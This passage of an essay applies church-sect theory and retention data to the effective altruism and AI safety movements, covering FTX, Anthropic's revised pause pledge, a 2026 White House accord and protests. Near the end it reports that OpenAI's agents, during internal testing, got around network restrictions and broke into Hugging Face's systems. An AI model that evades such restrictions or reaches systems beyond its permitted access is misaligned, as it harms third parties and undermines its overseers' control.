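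Coxon resembles Bromley's apostate in publicly denouncing two companies, but he doesn't fit the rest of the role. He described no deception or captivity. According to Ball, Hubinger supported Coxon's comments while still working at Anthropic. An organisation that regarded Coxon as a traitor would be unlikely to tolerate that. Ball finds it striking that a junior researcher's resignation caused such alarm when the claims were years old. Geoffrey Hinton, who has won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, had resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the same danger.

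All three men left a company and kept or strengthened their belief, the reverse of deconversion. They are also the people the public is most likely to hear about. An employee who gradually stops worrying has no reason to resign or write a post, so dramatic departures are weak evidence of which way opinion is moving inside the companies.

### How many people stay

Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on value drift*, reviewed six sets of evidence on how many people leave EA. He counted people as drop-outs only if they had both stopped engaging with the community and stopped doing work it considers valuable. His best sample was 69 people who attended a weekend retreat in 2014. Six years later, about ten had dropped out, including one of the 24 speakers and none of the 14 staff. The drop-out rate among everyone except the speakers was 20%.

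Todd's overall guesses are for people who leave or become less involved within five years:

| Group | Five-year rate |
|---|---|
| Highly engaged, with friends or colleagues in EA | 10% |
| The 2,000 or so most engaged people | 20% |
| Keen, but without many social ties in EA | 30% |
| Signed the giving pledge but little else | 40% |

The pattern fits Snow and Phillips, since people with ties inside the group stay longer. But the staff had already shown unusual commitment by 2014, and Todd was partly relying on his own and his colleagues' knowledge of who was still around. His broadest evidence came from comparing two EA Surveys. About 1,500 people answered in 2014, and 885 respondents in 2018 said they had joined by 2014, which suggests a loss of 40% in four years. But the two groups were not necessarily the same people, since some early members may have answered only the later survey and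 others may have stayed in EA without answering it.

Even with a membership list, it can be unclear who has left. Wildeford reports that each year 1.7% of people who had signed Giving What We Can's pledge resigned, and another 4.7% stopped replying. The loss over five years is about 8% if only resignations count, and about 28% if the members who stopped replying have also left.

Centre for Effective Altruism (2021) found that 50–70% of the people who used its projects in 2020 had used one again by the time it checked in 2021. Among conference attendees employed by EA organisations, the figure was 95.3%, almost the same as the yearly retention implied by Todd's figure of 20% dropout over five years. The 95.3% rate is weak evidence of conviction, though, because these attendees' jobs kept them in contact with the community.

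*Retention in EA* compares Todd's 20% dropout rate with five-year dropout rates for other movements, drawn from published studies. The rate was 54% for the most committed teenagers in the youth programmes of large Southern Baptist churches, and 53–77% for vegetarians. For volunteers in Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register black voters in Mississippi, estimates ran from 15% to 42%, depending on what counted as staying active. The post cautiously concludes that EA is probably a little better than average at keeping its most engaged members.

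A reader objected that the comparison held the Baptists to a stricter standard than EA. Only 8% of the keenest teenagers had fallen below moderate involvement, and on that measure the churches seemed to be doing slightly better than EA. The post's author replied that the study missed many people who had left because it recruited through church mailing lists. EA's surveys also miss many people who have left.

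### After FTX

Todd had warned that his rates might be too low because EA "hasn't been through a major public scandal". It went through one when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that, in a survey the following month, satisfaction with the community had fallen by between half a point and one point on a ten-point scale, but was still positive on average. About half of the respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about EA's central organisations, its leaders or the community's norms. One reader of the EA Forum version pointed out that people who had left because of FTX might not have answered the survey.

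Discontent outlasted the news coverage. *Updates on community health survey results*, a follow-up, found that 46% of respondents wanted the community to change more than it already had because of FTX, and 41% thought it lacked leadership. Trust in its main organisations had slipped a little further.

The EA newsletter gained about 290 subscribers a month before the collapse and later lost about 150 a month. The scandal may not explain the whole change, since the collapse also removed a major donor and left less money for outreach. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* reports "moderate decreases" in the use of its programmes in 2023 and 2024, then growth of 20–25% in 2025.

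That recovery doesn't mean the people who left came back. Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again* counts 10,000 actively engaged people in 2025, up from 8,000. Within that total, the number of visitors who looked closely at a board listing jobs and other openings rose from 504 to 1,273, while the number of regular readers who also wrote on the EA Forum stayed at about 1,800. The growth may therefore consist mostly of newcomers, who had less reason to be angry about 2022.

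These figures are also a poor measure of belief in AI risk. The FTX collapse and the release of ChatGPT happened in the same month, so someone who gave up on EA that winter could easily have become more worried about AI. Many people who took up AI safety afterwards had no need to join EA first.

### Evaporative cooling

In a 2007 essay, *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky suggested that when events go against a group, its doubters leave first, and the average belief of those who remain becomes more extreme even if nobody has changed their mind. The title refers to a way of cooling a trapped gas by letting its fastest atoms escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest. For example, if five members of a group have a P(doom) of 10% and five have 60%, the average is 35%. If three of the less worried members leave, it rises to about 46%. Yudkowsky added that the remaining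 members may then become more extreme themselves, because nobody is left to argue for moderation.

His main example was Martin's flood prophecy. He offered another explanation for the rise in fervour that Festinger had reported after the flood failed to come, but Kelly's archival work suggests that the group had been seeking converts all along and soon broke up, so there may have been no rise to explain. Jensen's sect doesn't support his explanation either, because the members who stayed became less fervent about Jensen's dates.

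The idea doesn't depend on Martin, though, because the arithmetic holds wherever moderates are more likely to leave. In Todd's retreat sample, less engaged people left more often. Engagement isn't the same as extreme belief, but the two may go together. In the FTX survey, highly engaged people were less keen for the community to look very different, averaging about 3.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 for the mildly engaged.

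If many discontented members had left after FTX, the remaining members should have become more loyal. The follow-up survey instead found slightly less trust and a continuing demand for change, so any gain in loyalty from these departures was too small to outweigh the loss of confidence among those who stayed.

The evidence on AI beliefs is no clearer. The Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey can't show cooling, because it compared the same people's answers and its panel is not a community that doubters would want to leave. Ballan notes that the 2024 EA Survey compares people's preferred causes with how engaged they are and tracks how those preferences have changed. Support for AI as a cause could grow because members changed their minds, newcomers arrived already worried, or people who preferred other causes left. Separating these explanations would require following the same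 people, including those who quit.

Resignations may have the opposite effect at AI companies. Each time someone like Kokotajlo or Coxon resigns out of fear, the average worry among staff falls a little, and the company loses a person who would have argued for caution. Hiring could easily reverse this, because people who worry about AI also apply for safety jobs. A company could measure the effect by asking its staff for their P(doom) every year and comparing the answers of those who later resigned with those of the people who stayed.

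## From outsider group to established institution

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction, he left a company that pays people to study that risk. In 2005 hardly any employer did, and most AI researchers had either never heard of the idea or thought it silly. Sociologists of religion have a theory about what moves groups between the margins and the establishment. They call a group in high tension with the society around it a *sect* and one in low tension a *church*.

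### Measuring tension with society

Weber distinguished churches, which people are normally born into, from sects, which they decide to join. By that test every AI safety group is a sect and always will be, so the test can't detect any change since 2005. In 1911 the theologian Ernst Troeltsch, an associate of Weber's, instead classified groups by how they deal with the secular order. In his scheme, which Virginia Commonwealth University's *Church and Sect* summarises, a church accepts that order and compromises Christian values to do so, whereas a sect rejects it. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Church-Sect Theory* notes that people can disagree about what counts as a compromise, while anyone can find out how members joined.

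In 1929 H. Richard Niebuhr, an American theologian, treated church and sect as two ends of a scale and asked how groups move along it. He claimed that a sect rarely remains a sect for more than a generation. The founders chose to join, often at a sacrifice, but their children grow up in the sect and need schools and trained ministers. Discipline and thrift also make members richer, so they have more to lose by quarrelling with their neighbours. AI safety has no members by birth, so its nearest equivalent to a second generation is the people who entered through a fellowship and took a salaried post, some of whom own shares in the companies they worry about.

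Later writers added so many criteria that they could no longer agree on how to classify a group. In 1963 the sociologist Benton Johnson reduced the criteria to one, whether a group accepts its social environment, as a church does, or rejects it, as a sect does. Bainbridge and Stark (1980), in *Sectarian Tension*, asked whether "tension" was too vague a concept. They came to measure it by *difference* in beliefs and behaviour, *separation* from outsiders, and *antagonism* between the group and everyone else.

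*Sectarian Groups and Social Issues* (Lawson, 2001) applies these measures to four American religious movements, including the Adventists, whom Lawson had studied through 3,500 interviews in 56 countries. Adventists refused military service in the Civil War, trained as unarmed medical orderlies in the First World War, and by 1972 let each member decide whether to serve. To get their medical school accredited, they also sent college teachers to secular universities for doctorates. The Mormons changed faster. Under threats from the federal government, they gave up polygamy and theocracy in the 1890s, and violence against them fell sharply.

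Niebuhr's path is common, but groups can also move the other way. Tension between Jehovah's Witnesses and American society rose steeply under their second president, who forbade members to celebrate Christmas and attacked governments and other churches.

### AI safety in 2005, 2015, 2023 and 2026

In 2005 the Singularity Institute still hoped to build a superintelligence itself, and the Future of Humanity Institute had just opened at Oxford. Supporters held beliefs far from ordinary opinion but lived and worked among other people. They also met little hostility, since few people bother to oppose a group they think will never matter. Critics who noticed the idea mostly joked about it. Farrell, in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, recalls one who called Kurzweil's prophecy "the Rapture of the Nerds".

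By 2015 the idea had respectable supporters. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had reached a wide audience. That January the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and thousands signed it, including leading AI researchers. The letter did not mention extinction. In December Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit so that, in Farrell's account, it would not evade the dangers of machine intelligence. Researchers who worried about extinction still tended to leave it out of their technical work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that discussed extinction at length.

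In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In November Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged there that AI could do catastrophic harm, and Britain set up an AI Safety Institute.

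Opposition grew in the same year. The investor Marc Andreessen complained of an AI-risk "cult" that was holding back a wonderful future. Other critics accused signatories of the 2023 letters of wanting regulation that would keep out competitors, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). Scholars of AI ethics, who study present harms such as discrimination, objected that talk of superintelligence crowded out their subject. Farrell writes that the summit left other questions to a separate "AI Fringe". The technologist Rachel Coldicutt organised a "Fringe of the Fringe" at the same time to discuss subjects missing from the summit's agenda, such as communities and power.

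Bostrom made the word "superintelligence" famous as the name of a danger, but by late 2026 the US government had made it an official term. On 29 September President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) quotes the White House's explanation that the term captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

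The same day, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord has four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to have an auditor in place by the end of the year and a first review by the board committees by 31 January 2027.

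Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for embedding outside evaluators in the companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself. The accord's four layers govern how companies monitor their models, but they do not pace the industry because they set no limit on how capable the models may become.

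| Date | Difference | Separation | Antagonism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Very high: the central belief is almost unknown | Modest: online lists and ordinary jobs | Low: jokes and indifference |
| 2015 | High, though milder wording hides some of it | Growing: the movement has its own forums and research institutes | Low to moderate: some researchers dismiss the fear |
| 2023 | Lower: company heads and governments accept a catastrophic risk | Mixed: members work in companies and government but share a social world | High: investors and ethics scholars attack the movement |
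| Late 2026 | Low on the existence of serious risk, high on a halt | Mixed, as in 2023 | High, and it comes from several sides |

Antagonism rose as difference fell, whereas all three measures should have fallen if AI safety were simply turning into a church. Mormons and Adventists mainly wanted society to leave them alone, so their concessions reduced conflict. AI safety groups want companies and governments to change, so they meet resistance as soon as anyone listens to them. A campaign against tobacco or slavery would probably show the same pattern. For such movements, difference and separation are better guides than antagonism to how established they have become.

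Difference also depends on whom a researcher asks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, of whom 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the claim that advanced AI systems with almost any goal will tend to seek things like self-preservation. Most of these experts shared the movement's concern without knowing one of its main arguments. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such concepts. The arguments may persuade people, or worried people may just read more about them.

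### Ahmed's study of the network

*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how a small circle came to supply so many advisers and researchers. They describe AI safety as an *epistemic community*, meaning people who share values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied four areas where its members produce knowledge: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. To show how these fit together, they imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, and chooses a career based on forum discussions. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted by other members.

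Adventists built their own schools and hospitals and often lived around them. AI safety workers joined companies, universities and government offices that belong to other people, but brought their own reading and trusted colleagues with them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that people worried about existential risk escaped academia's "baggage" by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. Adventist colleges made the opposite choice when they sought accreditation.

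Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she began her work in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's money was about to boost a tight-knit community. She said some computer science professors took grants from his foundation to free themselves from teaching and never looked into the ideas behind the money. She had also met people in EA-branded clothing who liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. Counting grant-holders or conference guests as believers therefore overstates how far the doctrine has spread.

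*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study's warnings that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that a small group has outsized influence on policy. It proposes that researchers publish their materials and let outsiders verify claims, which would be useful whether or not the warnings are right.

Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine parallel communities in depth. AI ethics scholars and economists also have friendly funders and a shared vocabulary, so without a comparison nobody can say whether AI safety is unusually insular or just a young academic field. Ahmed is also a critic of the AI safety community. She told Hendrix that nothing substantive happened at the Bletchley summit, and the journal issue that carried her paper grew out of the AI ethics side of the argument. Her evidence that members recruit through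 forums and career advice agrees with EA's own surveys, so her sympathies matter little on that point.

### What the movement gave up

Accommodation, in Troeltsch's sense, requires a group to give up something it once insisted on. The clearest candidate is Anthropic. The company had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

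This closely resembles the Adventists' change on military service, since in both cases a strict rule became conditional as it grew harder to keep. The Adventists were under pressure from conscription, whereas Anthropic's rivals were catching up. The change can also be defended without any loss of belief. A company that stops alone while equally capable rivals carry on gives up its influence and may not make anyone safer, so a person who still feared catastrophe could drop the lone pledge and campaign for everybody to slow down. Amodei's essay seven months later calls for such a general slowdown. But a coordinated slowdown would also suit a company near the front of the race, so either motive could have led to the same essay.

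Neither motive explains why Anthropic made the pledge, since rivals existed then too. The company most likely made it because a pause seemed distant and promising one required little sacrifice. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adds that such promises can weaken because companies design these frameworks themselves, without consulting the public. Churches at least have members who can object when doctrine changes.

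The British institute is a weaker example. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on threats such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. The new name drops "safety", the movement's own word, but the subjects the government set aside were those of AI ethics scholars. The institute kept its research on catastrophic misuse and within months was funding work on alignment. Because it is part of the state and was never a sect, its change of name is better evidence of what the government wanted than of what the movement believes.

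Members have meanwhile been changing their own label. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety, because they want larger political alliances than anyone attached to a niche ideology could build. Ahmed and her colleagues had already found forum users advising each other not to mention that a project was related to EA. The change could reflect falling tension, or equally the same belief under a less awkward name. Researchers would need to survey the same people privately and repeatedly to tell which, because public statements alone would suggest falling tension.

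### PauseAI, StopAI and MIRI

As a sect becomes more like a church, strict members often leave to found a new sect. AI safety had made such a split more likely by neglecting the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that for a decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, which gave the movement people inside AI laboratories, think tanks and the federal government. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 EA Forum post, complains that almost no major AI safety organisation had done any coalition-building or activism.

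PauseAI took up that work, but it is an unusual schism. According to its fundraising post, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, it has run a campaign across 12 national groups, held a conference at the European Parliament and "professionalised" its operations. PauseAI objected to the label "anti-AI" when Transformer described the protest groups in *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the group condemned all violence and intimidation after a 2026 attack that some opponents of AI celebrated. These are the habits of an organisation that wants access to ministers. Its members differ from company safety staff mainly in what they demand, and much less in whether they accept the rules of ordinary politics.

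StopAI, with its arrests and splinter groups, fits the theory better, but it also shows how little a small sect can achieve by strictness alone. The arrests convince onlookers that members are sincere, as costly signalling theory predicts, but the group is still small.

MIRI did not break away from another group. Its position hardened into a call for a halt as governments and companies came part of the way towards its concerns, much as the Witnesses' position hardened under their second president. Lawson argues that high tension leaves a sect free to take radical positions that a more respectable group can't. This fits MIRI, which sells no AI models and can call for a halt without asking its staff to give up their jobs. Its leaders say they changed position because alignment research failed. Both explanations can be true, because freedom from commercial pressure lets people say what they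 have concluded for other reasons.

Relations between the strict and the moderate are also friendlier than in most religious schisms, as Hubinger's support for Coxon showed. Members can differ more from outsiders who oppose AI for other reasons than from each other. Wennerberg notes that Gregory Conti, a conservative writer, would shut AI down permanently, whereas the AI Futures Project prefers a plan in which people slow down, solve alignment and build superintelligence by about 2040. The forecasters sound more moderate, but they want a far stranger future than Conti, who on this question has no objection to ordinary life.

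### Whether the movement moved or society did

Falling tension between two parties doesn't show which of them moved. Supporters of AI safety would say that they held still while the evidence brought everyone else towards them. Suppose a researcher scores how strictly people want to limit AI from 0 to 10, with *m* for the movement's average and *s* for society's, at an early date (1) and a late one (2). The share of the narrowing that comes from society is

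(s₂ − s₁) / [(m₁ − m₂) + (s₂ − s₁)]

If the movement goes from 9 to 8 and society from 1 to 4, the gap shrinks from 8 to 4, and society accounts for three-quarters of the change. The movement's average can mislead, because it would also fall from 9 to 8 if half the movement hardened to 10 and the other half softened to 6. MIRI and Anthropic roughly fit this pattern, which includes both accommodation and its opposite.

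Nobody has made these measurements, but the order of events favours the view that the technology changed minds. Donors and advocates had worked for years before 2023 with limited effect on governments. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within a year Britain had held its summit. The FTX scandal broke the same month as ChatGPT's release, so influence should have dipped if money and connections had been the main cause. In 2022 Ahmed had wondered whether the community might dissolve within a year, but instead watched it grow.

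ChatGPT can account for ministers' sudden interest in AI, but it doesn't explain whose advice the governments took. It also made present harms more visible, and scholars of AI ethics had been studying those for years. Lazar and Nelson observed in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting other kinds of safety work. The network that donors had built helps explain why extinction was the main subject at Bletchley.

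The events of 2026 show a similar mixture, in which an incident in July seems to have supplied the content of the accord and the movement some of its vocabulary. During internal testing that month, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Baker Botts links that incident and others like it to growing pressure from federal agencies, including a Federal Trade Commission investigation of the AI companies. Under the accord, the companies promise to make sure that models don't gain access to computer systems in unexpected ways, which describes the July incident almost exactly. They also promise to monitor the "alignment" of their models, a word that came from the movement.

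Street protests took place both before and after the July incident, so they are a useful check on its effect. More than 300 people marched past the London offices of AI companies in February 2026. In November, PauseAI's British branch marched to Downing Street, and News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) again reported "hundreds" of people. These are rough figures for two different routes, but they give no sign that the incident brought many new people to the cause. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes three marchers, all of whom talked about human extinction, which was already the movement's message before July.

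The wider public is concerned about AI, but apparently not about extinction. In a pre-registered trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026, Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, had people read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Extinction was the least effective subject, scoring 14 out of 100, according to the EA Forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. An earlier American poll of 2,407 people, published by an EA group, had found 59% in favour of the 2023 calls for a pause. Agreeing with a statement in a paid survey requires no action, so both results can be right. If society is moving towards the movement, it is accepting the movement's policies faster than its central belief.

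Several findings would separate a movement that accommodated from a society that changed its mind:

- *The movement's demands.* Under accommodation they shrink when members gain jobs, money or access. If society moved, they stay the same while outsiders adopt them. Archived forum posts and policy papers could show this year by year.
- *People outside the network.* If the technology is responsible, officials with no ties to AI safety should grow more worried at about the same time as those who have them. One of the scholars whom Hendrix interviewed, Jacob Metcalf, says that EA and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. Researchers could compare the offices that received a fellow with those that applied and did not.
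- *The kind of worry.* After the July incident, concern should have risen most about hacking and loss of control over agents. Repeating the March trial with the same questions would test this cheaply.
- *What happens in a quiet period.* If several years pass without another serious incident, governments that were reacting to events should lose interest, as they did after earlier technological scares. Institutes and audit rules that keep their budgets through such a period would suggest that the movement's outlook had taken hold in government.
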